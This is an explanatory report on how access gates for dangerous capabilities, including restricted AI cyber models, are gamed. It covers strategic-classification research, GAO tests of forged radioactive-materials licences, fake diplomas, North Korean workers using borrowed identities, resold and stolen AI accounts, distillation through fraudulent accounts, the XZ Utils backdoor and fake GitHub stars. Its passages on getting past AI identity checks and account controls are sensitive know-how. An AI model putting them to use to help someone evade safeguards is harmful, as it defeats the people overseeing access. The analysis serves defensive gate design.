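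The adjustment assumes the gatekeeper knows how much applicants would spend to raise their scores, which is a larger problem for access gates. In the example, everyone would spend up to 2. An applicant willing to spend 20 could climb from the bottom of the scale to the top and pass any threshold. The model also assumes the correct decision depends on applicants' original features. If an honest tester and a malicious one start with the same certificates and references, any threshold will admit both or reject both.

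### What honest applicants pay

With a threshold of 8, the gatekeeper makes no mistakes, but half of the qualified applicants start below it and must bear a cost to reach it. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the average cost to qualified applicants of being accepted. The last column of the table shows it for the example. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, any rule that performs better under gaming than the one a gatekeeper would use without gaming also imposes a higher social burden.

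The gain in accuracy from a given increase in burden can vary a lot. Moving the threshold from 6 to 7 halves the errors and adds 0.125 to the average burden on qualified applicants. Moving it from 7 to 8 removes the remaining errors but adds three times as much burden. Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should often choose a threshold somewhere in between. This is reasonable for a loan or a university place, but less convincing for a very dangerous capability, because the errors that remain at 7 are all false acceptances. A threshold of 9 would be a mistake in either case, since it adds to the burden and also rejects qualified people.

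Raising the threshold also burdens some qualified applicants more than others. Suppose some equally qualified applicants pay 2 for each extra point instead of 1, perhaps because the nearest exam centre is abroad. At a threshold of 7, they would all still apply. At 8, those who start between 6 and 7 would have to pay between 2 and 4 for access worth 2, so they would give up. A quarter of the qualified people in this group would lose access because of an increase aimed at other people.

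Even when costs are the same, the burden can differ between groups because qualified members of one group may start with lower scores for reasons unrelated to the target property. Milli and colleagues give the example of grammatical errors on a job application, which may suggest carelessness in a native speaker but have a more innocent explanation in a non-native speaker. They also examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. When the researchers assumed a fixed cost for each extra point, raising the threshold widened the gap in burden between the two groups, whatever cost they chose.

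### Rewarding real improvement

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, object to Hardt and colleagues treating every change an applicant makes as gaming, because the gatekeeper wants some of those changes. For example, a firm that turns on stronger login protection to qualify for access becomes harder to steal from, whatever its motive.

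"How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?" analyzes when a rule can make useful effort the applicant's best choice. In its example, a student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If the grade depends only on the test, the student gains more by cheating than by studying. If the grade is the sum of the two scores, an hour of studying adds 4 points, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3. The teacher can therefore get the student to study by choosing the right weights, even though studying is the slower way to raise either score alone.

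Changing the weights on the scores can't always make studying worthwhile. If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each score, the student could get the same marks with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, whatever the weights. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. When it isn't possible, a weighted sum of the scores is enough to reward studying, and a more complicated rule couldn't reward any effort that a weighted sum can't.

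People who control access have a reason to ask for several kinds of evidence that the same honest work produces. Regular testing under supervision, for example, prepares someone for a practical exam and also earns client references. Shortcuts such as cramming for the exam or getting a reference from a generous friend each help with only one of the two. But if both shortcuts are easy enough, asking for both kinds of evidence won't help.

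Most gates also have a pass mark. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) adapts the model to this case, where applicants put in enough effort to have a reasonably high chance of passing instead of always trying to score higher. A gate can therefore lead firms to improve their skills or security up to the mark, but it gives them little reason to go further. It also has no obvious way to improve their intentions, since someone who plans to misuse access can do the same useful work.

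### Relying less on data that applicants can change

A gatekeeper can also keep a manipulable indicator but give it less weight. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much less. In their model, the gatekeeper sees a number *x* for each applicant:

*x* = η + *m*βγ

Here η is what the number would be without gaming, which is what the gatekeeper wants to know. The weight the gatekeeper puts on the number is β, the applicant's ability to game it is γ, and *m* is how high the stakes are or how easy the number is to manipulate. Applicants game the number more when the gatekeeper gives it more weight. The gatekeeper then can't tell whether an applicant with a high number is good or just skilled at gaming.

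The table below uses their main numerical example, in which η and γ vary equally and independently and *m* is 1. The errors follow from their formula, assuming the gatekeeper corrects for the average amount of gaming.

| How the gatekeeper sets the weight | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the number | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assumes nobody will game it | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimates after each round of gaming until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
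| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Trusting the number completely is as bad as ignoring it. Most of the improvement comes from adjusting for gaming. Lowering the weight further, from 0.68 to 0.59, gives everyone less reason to game, which makes the data more informative. Because 0.68 already fits the data as well as possible, a slightly lower weight barely worsens the fit. The extra gain is small here, but Frankel and Kartik show that it can be large when the best applicants are the worst at gaming.

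The lower weight is hard to maintain. Once applicants game less, the data look more trustworthy, and a gatekeeper who re-estimated the weight would want to raise it to 0.74, which would bring the gaming back. Competition adds to the difficulty, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores is at a disadvantage against banks that use them fully.

The weight a gatekeeper should give an indicator falls towards zero as the stakes rise. A client reference might deserve a fair amount of weight when a firm wants slightly better malware analysis, but very little when it wants help attacking the control systems of a power grid. This is awkward for gatekeepers, who naturally respond to higher stakes by asking for more references.

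Frankel and Kartik's model also shows that raising the threshold worked so well in the earlier example because everyone had the same costs, which let the gatekeeper predict the gaming and subtract it. When some applicants are much better at gaming than others, a higher threshold can't recover the lost information. This result assumes the gatekeeper doesn't value the ability to game, and it can reverse if the gatekeeper values it enough. That might apply to penetration testers, whose job includes finding ways round rules.

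### Secret or published criteria

If people game a rule because they know it, the gatekeeper could keep it secret. Lenders often give this reason for hiding how they calculate credit scores, and it has some merit. Applicants can't buy books just to qualify if they don't know that the gatekeeper counts them. They also need time to work out a new rule, so the gatekeeper has an advantage until they form groups to swap advice. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's recommendations.

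Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the rules secret is unreliable, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions. Applicants may also learn the rules by applying repeatedly. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. Secrecy also gives up the chance to reward real improvement, since a firm can't raise its security to a standard it has never seen.

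Secrecy affects the three applicants in the earlier example differently. The honest professional, who applies once and knows nobody at the company, may be refused for leaving out a document they could easily have provided. The opportunist may give up, which is a benefit. The state-backed team, the most dangerous of the three, can afford to hire someone who knows the process, so secrecy is least effective against it.

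The case for publishing a requirement is strongest when the easiest way to meet it is to have the quality it stands for. A difficult, supervised practical exam is still decent evidence of skill after everyone has read the syllabus. An indicator that is easy to imitate, like the number of books in a house, loses its value once published, so a gatekeeper that relies on it has to keep it secret and expect it to become less useful over time. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for good performance. That seems right for small signs of fraud, but a gate that depends mainly on such signs is fragile.

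A gatekeeper can also publish its requirements but keep secret which claims it will check. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies the missing lever as the risk of an audit. Unlike a higher threshold, an audit burdens an honest applicant with little more than answering questions. Suppose the gatekeeper investigates one application in five, and a lie that it discovers costs the applicant $200,000 in fines and lost business. The expected cost of lying is then $40,000, which is more than access is worth to the opportunist but far less than the $5 million it is worth to the state-backed team.

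## How are credentials forged, bought and borrowed?

The state-backed team in the earlier example could spend millions of dollars on a false history. Many real frauds have cost far less, because the gatekeeper looked at a document without asking where it came from or whether it belonged to the person presenting it. Some of the clearest evidence comes from covert tests, in which investigators with official permission pose as applicants to see how well a gate works.

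### Three tests of US radioactive-materials licensing

Hospitals use radioactive materials to treat cancer, and industrial firms use them to find flaws in welds. Terrorists could use the same materials in a dirty bomb, which scatters them with conventional explosives. A US buyer therefore needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or, in most states, from the state's own regulator. The rules sort quantities into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. Category 3 starts at a quantity large enough to cause permanent injury, and category 2 starts at ten times that quantity.

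The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has tested this system three times. In 2007 it set up a shell company with no real business, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave the company a genuine licence in 28 days. GAO then altered the licence and, according to its report *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), used the altered version to secure commitments to buy a dangerous quantity of material.

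GAO made its fake companies more convincing for the test it published in 2016. It created three, each with different staff and a rented storefront or warehouse. NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* describes their applications to an NRC regional office and two states for a licence to hold a single radioactive source of the kind used to survey wells. The NRC office and one of the states visited in May 2015, found inadequate safety facilities and asked for information missing from the applications. Neither issued a licence. In August a reviewer from the other state visited under essentially the same guidance and handed over a licence at the end of the visit. That state later found the reviewer hadn't followed all of its procedures.

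The two refusals don't show that the regulators could detect a fake company. The inspectors objected to poor facilities and incomplete forms, and nothing in the NRC's account suggests that either regulator suspected one. An impostor with more money could have installed proper storage and filled in the forms. The visits still made the fraud more expensive, and they stopped it where staff completed every step.

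GAO used the one genuine licence to order a 16-curie source from one company, then used an altered copy to order a second source from another. Neither company could see the other's order, and both were ready to deliver, but GAO stopped before buying anything. Each order was for a category 3 quantity, but the combined 32 curies would have been category 2, which is subject to stricter checks.

After learning of the test, the state revoked the licence and told the vendors. The NRC ran extra training on site visits and wrote to the state regulators telling them to stop assuming that applicants were acting in good faith.

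For the third test, published in 2022, GAO didn't apply for a licence. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* says that GAO set up five shell companies with websites and counterfeit licences but rented no premises. The improved site visits made no difference, because regulators don't inspect companies that have never applied. GAO bought a category 3 quantity of radioactive material from each of two US vendors, and its investigators refused the shipments on delivery so that the material went straight back.

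The rules had allowed this gap. A vendor selling a category 1 or 2 quantity must verify the buyer's licence with the regulator or through an NRC database, but for category 3 the vendor could simply obtain a copy of the licence.

One attempt in the third test failed because a foreign vendor, though ready to sell, first contacted the state regulator to verify the licence. The regulator recognised the forgery and told the FBI, which contacted GAO. US rules didn't require the vendor to check, and GAO noted that checking was against the vendor's financial interest. Researchers have since run a similar test on companies that sell synthetic DNA.

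There were too few attempts to estimate a false acceptance rate, and GAO's investigators knew the licensing system well from their earlier audits. But in 2022 they used only publicly available information and technology, so a criminal wouldn't have needed inside help to do the same.

### Why the vendors still don't have to call

GAO asked the NRC to immediately require vendors to verify category 3 licences with the regulator. The NRC agreed that vendors should do this but wanted to require it through its normal rulemaking, which would take until at least the end of 2023. Its officials could have issued an emergency order, but they said a dirty bomb with a category 3 quantity of radioactive material wouldn't do enough damage to justify one.

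The two agencies counted different kinds of damage. The NRC considers only prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation, which are unlikely even with much larger quantities. GAO also counts deaths during evacuations, clean-up costs and economic disruption. In 2019 an accident at the University of Washington involving about 1 curie of caesium-137, less than a category 3 quantity, cost $156 million. GAO's argument is stronger, mainly because the remedy was so easy. A phone call to the regulator is little trouble for an honest buyer, so requiring one would reduce false acceptances without adding many false rejections.

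In March 2024 the NRC's commissioners announced that they couldn't reach a decision on the draft rule, which left it unapproved, and GAO had recorded no further action as of March 2026. The commission had also deadlocked in 2009, when it split two to two on whether to add category 3 sources to the national tracking system.

Since the first test, the NRC has introduced that tracking system for the two most dangerous categories and a database for verifying licences. But as of 2022, 30 states didn't enter their category 3 licences in the system that feeds the database, so vendors might still have to verify those licences by phone. The NRC also agreed to make licences harder to forge, for example with QR codes, but postponed the work in favour of other upgrades. It expects to finish testing these features in early 2027, almost twenty years after GAO first altered a licence.

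### Diplomas from real schools

Calling the issuer exposes a forgery only if the issuer is honest. In January 2023 federal prosecutors in Florida announced charges against 25 people over the sale of more than 7,600 fake nursing diplomas. The diplomas came from real nursing schools, so a hospital that phoned the school might well have heard that the diploma was genuine. The buyers hadn't done the required courses or clinical training, but the diplomas let them sit the national licensing exam, and some passed and worked as nurses.

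The exam was a second gate, and it presumably stopped many buyers who knew little about nursing. Those who passed must have known a fair amount, perhaps from other jobs in healthcare. But a pass is weaker evidence that someone can look after a patient safely. Nursing students learn to do that through supervised training on a ward, which the buyers had skipped. Licensing boards require a diploma as well as an exam partly because the exam can't test what students learn there.

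A penetration tester's certificate could fail in the same way. Anthropic can look it up in the issuer's directory, but if the issuer has sold certificates, the directory will list the buyers alongside everyone who earned one.

### The contractor who lent his clearance

A fraudster can also buy or borrow a whole identity. North Korea sends thousands of IT workers to take remote jobs under false names, which earns the government money despite international sanctions. An accomplice in the United States usually receives the employer's laptop and keeps it online so that the worker can control it from abroad. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, pleaded guilty over a scheme that stole Americans' identities and sold them to some of these IT workers, who got jobs at 40 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian Pleads Guilty in DC in Laptop Farm Scheme*.

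John Allen Kurrle Jr., a 62-year-old from Virginia with a top-secret security clearance, let others apply for jobs with his identity and clearance, according to Potomac Local News' *Gainesville man pleads guilty in North Korean remote-employment scheme* (2026). He worked for a defence contractor from June to August 2025, and pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. He accepts that the scheme probably benefited North Korea but says he didn't know of the connection at the time.

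The conspirators made at least 88 applications, often for sensitive work with government contractors, and received nine offers with salaries of $120,000 to $190,000. *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026) describes one of the jobs, based on court records. A company in Ventura, California, hired an impostor using Kurrle's name as a software engineer on a generative AI project for part of the US military, and sent a laptop to Kurrle's house. During a video call to verify employment eligibility, the company noticed that the person on the screen didn't match Kurrle's age or physical characteristics. It ended the job before the impostor did any work on the military contract.

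If an employer had checked Kurrle's clearance with the government, the government would presumably have confirmed that it was genuine. The video call worked because it tested whether the person doing the job was the person who held the clearance. But the call came after the company had shipped a laptop, and the company paid almost $2,200 for 32 hours of onboarding.

Nine of the 88 applications led to offers, or about 10 per cent. Employers may have missed the deception more often than that, because the other 79 applications may have failed for ordinary reasons, such as a stronger candidate. The court records don't compare these results with those of honest applicants, who are also often rejected. An offer also doesn't guarantee access, because employers make some of their checks afterwards. The longest job under Kurrle's name lasted about three weeks and paid $4,800.

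Other cases suggest this scheme was unusually unprofitable. Christina Chapman of Arizona helped workers hold jobs at more than 300 companies, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman pleads guilty in fraud scheme that illegally generated $17 million* (2025). SecurityWeek describes a scheme that targeted 64 companies, in which a man named Prince hosted laptops in Florida. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) reports that the Justice Department charged 14 people in October 2026 over jobs at more than 70 companies. The averages below are rough because several of the totals are minimums.

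| Case | US companies | Money received | Average per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | More than 300 | Over $17 million | About $57,000 |
| October 2026 indictment (alleged) | More than 70 | About $3 million | About $43,000 |
| Prince | 64 | More than $900,000 | About $14,000 |
| Kurrle | 2 known to have paid | About $7,000 | About $3,500 |

$57,000 is roughly four to six months' pay at the salaries offered to the false Kurrle. Many of the workers in the Chapman case therefore probably kept their jobs long enough to do real work and see much of their employers' systems. These figures cover only schemes that investigators discovered, so they can't show how many impostors still have jobs.

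Employers have become better at spotting impostors, and the workers have adapted. The FBI says the workers now pay US citizens to attend the interviews and take the drug tests themselves, and look for people under financial strain because they are easier to recruit. If Kurrle had joined the video call himself, the company in Ventura would have seen the right face. The practice isn't entirely new, since three Americans who lent their identities between 2019 and 2022 also helped the workers through employee screening, SecurityWeek reports.

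Some schemes add false qualifications to a borrowed name. The Justice Department's *Maryland Man Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud* describes how Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong got remote developer jobs by making false statements about his education, training and experience, so that people in China could do the work. An employer who compared Vong's face with his passport would have found a match, so checking his education would have been more useful.

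The FBI concludes that no single warning sign is enough, because the workers' habits resemble normal remote work. Otto reports that the bureau recommends several kinds of checks throughout employment and warns that overly broad filters would screen out qualified applicants. For instance, a company that rejected everyone who connects through a privacy service would lose some honest engineers.

Identity checks for AI access have the same weakness. Anthropic's live selfie check for applicants to its cyber programme is similar to the Ventura video call. A willing accomplice could pass the selfie check in person and then hand over the account.

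### The market in AI accounts

Some attackers offer no credentials and just tell a model that they are security professionals doing authorised work. Others want an account under a name that nobody can trace to them. Resellers sell these accounts, and Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, found discounts of 70 to 90 per cent on official prices. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login and identity software and so benefits if companies worry about this, but much of Okta's evidence comes from data its researchers examined directly.

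Many resellers rely on fake sign-ups. One service described in Okta's *Free tokens for sale* pooled accounts that held free introductory credit from a cloud company, then passed its customers' prompts through them. A configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 users, 872 of them active. Tom's Hardware reports that resellers in China sometimes substitute a different model for the one customers paid for, and collect customers' prompts to sell as training data.

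Resale undermines identity checks because the AI company sees only the reseller's account. Even if the company has verified the reseller's passport, it doesn't know who the reseller's customers are.

AI developers can operate on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. The accounts generated over 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 each. A busy programmer could reach that number, so many of the accounts may have looked normal in isolation. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, which shared payment methods, timing and near-identical prompts. The vendors in GAO's tests each saw only one modest order and could not compare buyers in this way.

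One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. Anthropic says that people setting up such accounts most often exploited its routes for education, security research and startups, and it has since tightened verification on all three. These routes offer special terms to groups that usually deserve them, which gives outsiders a reason to pose as members. Anthropic later built its main trusted-access programme for one of these groups, security researchers.

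An attacker can also steal an account that somebody else opened honestly. When a user logs in, the browser stores a session token, which keeps the user logged in. Malware can copy the token, and a thief who loads it into another browser may not have to log in. In August 2026, criminals released data from 5,871 infected computers for free. Okta examined the data and found 561 Anthropic session tokens, 164 of them unexpired, and 24 working API keys for other AI services. The unexpired tokens could have given a thief access to at most 164 accounts. The real number may be lower, because some owners may already have ended those sessions and one account can have several tokens. The data was one free sample from a much larger trade.

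OpenAI's hardware security keys don't close this gap, because someone who steals a session doesn't need to log in. A service can close it by tying each session to one device, which some browsers now support but few services have adopted. It can also accept requests only from approved network addresses, as OpenAI does by default for GPT-6 Cyber's API.

Stolen access can last long enough to do serious harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The company had presumably opened its account honestly, so a stricter check at sign-up wouldn't have helped. Capping spending on the key or restricting its use to the company's own network might have helped.

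Most of this evidence concerns ordinary accounts. Of the misuse cases Anthropic published from December 2025 to August 2026, only one, a case of illicit distillation, involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. This is mildly encouraging for restricted access, though Anthropic selected the cases for being notable and can report only misuse it detected.

### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

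A group of forum members reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview through an Anthropic contractor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that they had been using the model regularly since the day Anthropic announced it, two weeks earlier. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that the group guessed the model's location with help from information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from another company.

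Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems, according to SiliconANGLE. The group's source told Bloomberg that the members hadn't used the model for cybersecurity.

The weakness was among people who had access because they worked on Anthropic's behalf, a separate group from the partners Anthropic had picked for Project Glasswing. These reports don't show that any of those partners misused or leaked the model.

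David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. If 2,000 people each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking access in a year, independently of one another, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. Lindner also said that China must already have the model if a random online forum could reach it. That doesn't follow, because the forum had a member on the inside, but a well-funded intelligence service could try to recruit an insider.

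### Which checks defeat which routes

The table ranks the routes from easiest to hardest to stop. The order is a judgement based on these cases, on the assumption that the gatekeeper makes the check.

| Route | Check that defeats it | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim to be a professional | Any evidence from outside the conversation | The evidence may itself be false |
| Forged or altered document | Confirmation from the issuer | The issuer may have no usable record |
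| Stolen session or API key | Tying access to the owner's device or network | Malware can work from the owner's own device |
| Stolen identity | Comparing the person's face with the genuine document | An impostor may get access before the comparison |
| Large task split between accounts or vendors | Comparing activity across all of them | Vendors may not share records, and resellers mix in other customers' traffic |
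| Genuine credential from a careless or corrupt issuer | Inspecting the premises or testing the skill directly | Applicants can stage premises, and exams leave things out |
| Identity or account lent by its owner | Repeated checks on who is using it, and monitoring of what they do | The owner can turn up for each check |

Forged credentials are among the easiest to detect because a single call to the school can expose them, however good the copy is. That call makes a bought diploma look more convincing, since the school that sold it confirms it. To catch a nurse with a bought diploma, someone has to test the nurse's skills or investigate the school, and both take much longer.

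Lending is hardest to stop because the name, the face and the clearance all belong to a real person who is willing to help. Monitoring can catch the borrower only after access has begun, and a borrower who does the job competently may go unnoticed for months. An identity check at least gives investigators a real name. The person who did the work in Kurrle's name may be out of reach of US courts, but Kurrle is due to be sentenced on 28 January 2027 and faces up to 20 years in prison. The threat of prison is likely to deter some potential lenders, though perhaps not the people desperate for money whom the recruiters now look for.

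## Can a good track record be manufactured?

The frauds described so far all involved something false, such as an altered licence or a face that didn't match the name. An attacker can also earn a good track record by doing good work, as happened with XZ Utils, an open-source software project. In open-source software, volunteers publish code that anyone may read and improve, and people gain authority mainly by contributing.

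### Two years of useful work

XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression tools that many Linux systems depend on. In 2021 Lasse Collin maintained it almost alone, as an unpaid hobby. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project their first patch, a harmless settings file, on 29 October 2021. Jia Tan then sent more small improvements, and Collin began merging them into the code in early 2022.

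That April, someone using the name Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. Someone using the name Dennis Ens joined in in May. Collin answered in June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens replied with sympathy and suggested that Collin hand the project to someone else. Many of the complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, so the attacker probably invented these people to get Jia Tan promoted.

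On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they issued their first release. In January 2024 they moved the project's website to a service they controlled.

The target was OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ itself, but several versions of Linux modify OpenSSH so that it also loads XZ's code. On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added the main part of a backdoor, hidden in files that looked like test data. The next day they published version 5.6.0 of XZ, with a script that built the backdoor into the finished software. Anyone with the secret key could then run commands on an affected server without logging in.

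Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on his test systems used too much processing power. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that a refused login took 0.8 seconds with the new version and 0.3 seconds without it. He published his warning on 29 March, five weeks after the release. The Linux versions that had adopted the backdoored code by then were mostly pre-releases. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, attribute the discovery partly to luck and know of no case of anyone using the backdoor.

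### Why no check for forgery would have worked

Collin later reviewed Jia Tan's changes one by one. In notes published by Tukaani, the home of the XZ project, he marked nearly all of them as fine, sometimes after small corrections. Przymus and Durieux count eight malicious changes. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) puts Jia Tan's total output at over 500 patches in several projects, so less than 2 per cent were malicious. Most of Jia Tan's contributions to XZ are still in the code, according to *Beneath the Mask* (2025).

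The signature on the software was also genuine. Collin, writing as Larhzu, states in *xz backdoor* that Jia Tan created and signed both backdoored releases. As a maintainer, Jia Tan was entitled to sign them. A user who checked the signature would have learned, correctly, that the release came from someone the project trusted.

Przymus and Durieux found that Jia Tan contributed more documentation and translation than program code. Such work builds a steady record without attracting much scrutiny, and automatic tools make it easy to produce. Jia Tan also put in an unusual amount of time and gained expertise quickly. A careful observer might have found this pattern odd, but enthusiastic volunteers work the same way, and Przymus and Durieux accept that maintainers usually can't tell the difference. A project would soon run short of help if it treated every keen newcomer as a suspect.

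Knowing who Jia Tan was might have helped more. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a US government meeting on software supply chains in July 2025 stressed the importance of identifying the people behind the software they use. An identity check would have forced the attacker to give their real name or use someone else's, as the North Korean workers did, though it wouldn't have revealed the plan.

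Outsiders can't be certain that Jia Tan planned the attack from the first patch. Freund considered the possibility that someone had taken over an honest developer's computer, but thought this less likely because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes in public. The complaints posted under invented identities in 2022 also suggest a long plan. The distinction makes little difference to a gatekeeper, since an honest contributor who turns malicious after two years has the same record as an attacker who waited two years.

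### When betrayal pays

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust a person with unknown motives. People become credible by repeatedly providing accurate information or useful services, and in some circumstances it is then in their interest to "cash in" on their reputation.

A simple version of the argument fits in one formula. Let *v* be what a deceiver gains each month by staying trusted. Let δ, a number below 1, be the value today of one dollar received next month. If the deceiver stays trusted indefinitely, the total value today is:

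*v* + δ*v* + δ²*v* + … = *v*/(1 − δ)

Suppose a betrayal brings a single gain of *B* and ends all trust for good. With the same access every month, a deceiver who cares only about money will betray when:

*B* > *v*/(1 − δ)

A patient person has a δ close to 1, which makes the right-hand side large. Such a person therefore behaves well as long as the available betrayals are small. They also behave well when a much larger betrayal will become available later, because betraying early would lose them that chance.

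For example, a security tester might earn $5,000 a month from work with an AI company's basic tier and could make a one-time $20,000 by misusing it. After 24 months without misuse, the company would offer an advanced tier, which the tester could misuse for $2 million. With δ at 0.99, the tester's options are worth the following today.

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Misuse the basic tier immediately | $20,000 |
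| Never misuse anything | $500,000 |
| Behave for 24 months, then misuse the advanced tier | $1,680,000 |

The third plan is easily the best for the deceiver, and for two years it looks exactly like the second. If 1 per cent of applicants think this way, so will 1 per cent of those who reach the advanced tier with a perfect record. The company has learned that these people won't give up $500,000 for $20,000, which is also true of most honest people, but it hasn't tested what they would do for $2 million.

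Jia Tan may have earned nothing from the useful work, in which case *v* was negative and the 28 months before the backdoor were an investment. The attack still made sense if a secret way into large numbers of servers was worth more than the work cost. For an intelligence service, two years of one programmer's time would be a modest expense.

### New names for old offenders

A bad record is only useful if it follows the person who earned it. On many websites, people can leave a bad record behind by opening a new account. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group banished her, she joined another.

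Friedman and Resnick analyse the problem as a repeated game between strangers. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or cheat. Both get 1 point if they cooperate and nothing if they both cheat, but if only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. If names are permanent, everyone can see who cheated and punish them in the next round, so players cooperate. But if new names are free, a cheat can take the 2 points, open a new account and meet the next victim as a newcomer with no record of cheating.

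The usual answer is to let established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it until they have a record of their own. This makes starting again under a new name unattractive enough to discourage cheating. It also loses some of the benefit of cooperation, because most newcomers are honest. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better. A community where people can easily change names therefore has to accept some distrust of newcomers, even if it would rather welcome them.

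Anthropic requires a testing firm without accreditation to have been registered for at least a year, which works partly like these dues. A firm that loses access can't register a new company and apply the next day. The rule also delays honest new firms by up to a year.

An entry fee is simpler, but people differ in how much they mind paying it. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, members stay for ten rounds on average, and a dollar matters a hundred times less to rich members than to poor ones. Suppose $1 is worth one point to a poor member. Cheating gains an extra point, so the fee for a new name must exceed $100 to deter the rich. But ten rounds of cooperation are worth only ten points, so no poor member would pay the fee. The signalling model has the same difficulty with a state-backed team.

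Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is to give each person one permanent pseudonym per community. An intermediary checks the person's identity and certifies the pseudonym without seeing it. Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto a letter the signer hasn't read. Members keep their privacy but can't escape a bad record by changing names. The method works less well against someone who can borrow another person's identity.

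### One person posing as many

When names are easy to create, one person can also pose as many. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines this problem in computer networks that spread work over many machines so that no single dishonest machine can do much damage. That protection fails if one attacker owns all the machines.

A network without a central authority can require each participant to prove that it has separate resources, for instance by solving a puzzle that takes a computer some time. Douceur shows that an attacker with a hundred times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can still pose as a hundred participants. If the network doesn't test everyone at the same moment, the attacker can reuse its resources to create any number of identities.

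Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't prevent manufactured track records. If a community accepts anyone recommended by three members, an attacker who controls three false members can use them to recommend any number of others. The recommendations look like independent evidence but all come from one person. Three client references submitted at an access gate have the same weakness if one owner controls all three clients.

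Collin was in a similar position in 2022. He appeared to have one helpful volunteer and several impatient users, whose complaints made it look as if the community wanted the volunteer promoted. He had no easy way to tell that the volunteer and the users might all be the same person or team.

A trusted authority can stop one person from posing as many by giving each person exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that this requires someone to check people by hand or in person, which is expensive, and to find and cancel lost or stolen identities. Open-source projects chose openness partly to avoid such barriers, but an AI company that already checks passports has less reason to object to them.

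### Records that people can count

Counting achievements is quicker than evaluating them, so gatekeepers and employers often rely on counts. GitHub, the main website for open-source projects, lets users give a project a star, and developers often use the total when they choose software. Investors look at it too. Several merchants sell stars, usually in batches of at least 50.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) estimates the size of the trade from records of 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. Its tool looked for accounts that starred one project and did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects at about the same time. It flagged 6.0 million stars, slightly under 2 per cent of the total.

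The share was much higher among projects gaining attention. In July 2024, the worst month, 16.66 per cent of the projects that received at least 50 stars showed signs of a fake-star campaign. The tool can't prove that any particular star is fake, but by January 2025 about 90 per cent of the projects it linked to campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5 per cent of similar projects chosen at random. Many of the projects that disappeared probably spread malware disguised as pirated software or game cheats.

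Buying GitHub stars seems to be a poor way to win lasting attention. Hao He and colleagues found that the promotional effect lasted less than two months and that the fake stars then became a liability. Only 78 of the 18,617 projects with fake-star campaigns reached GitHub's trending page. But a malware author, or someone applying for a job or for access, may not need more than two months.

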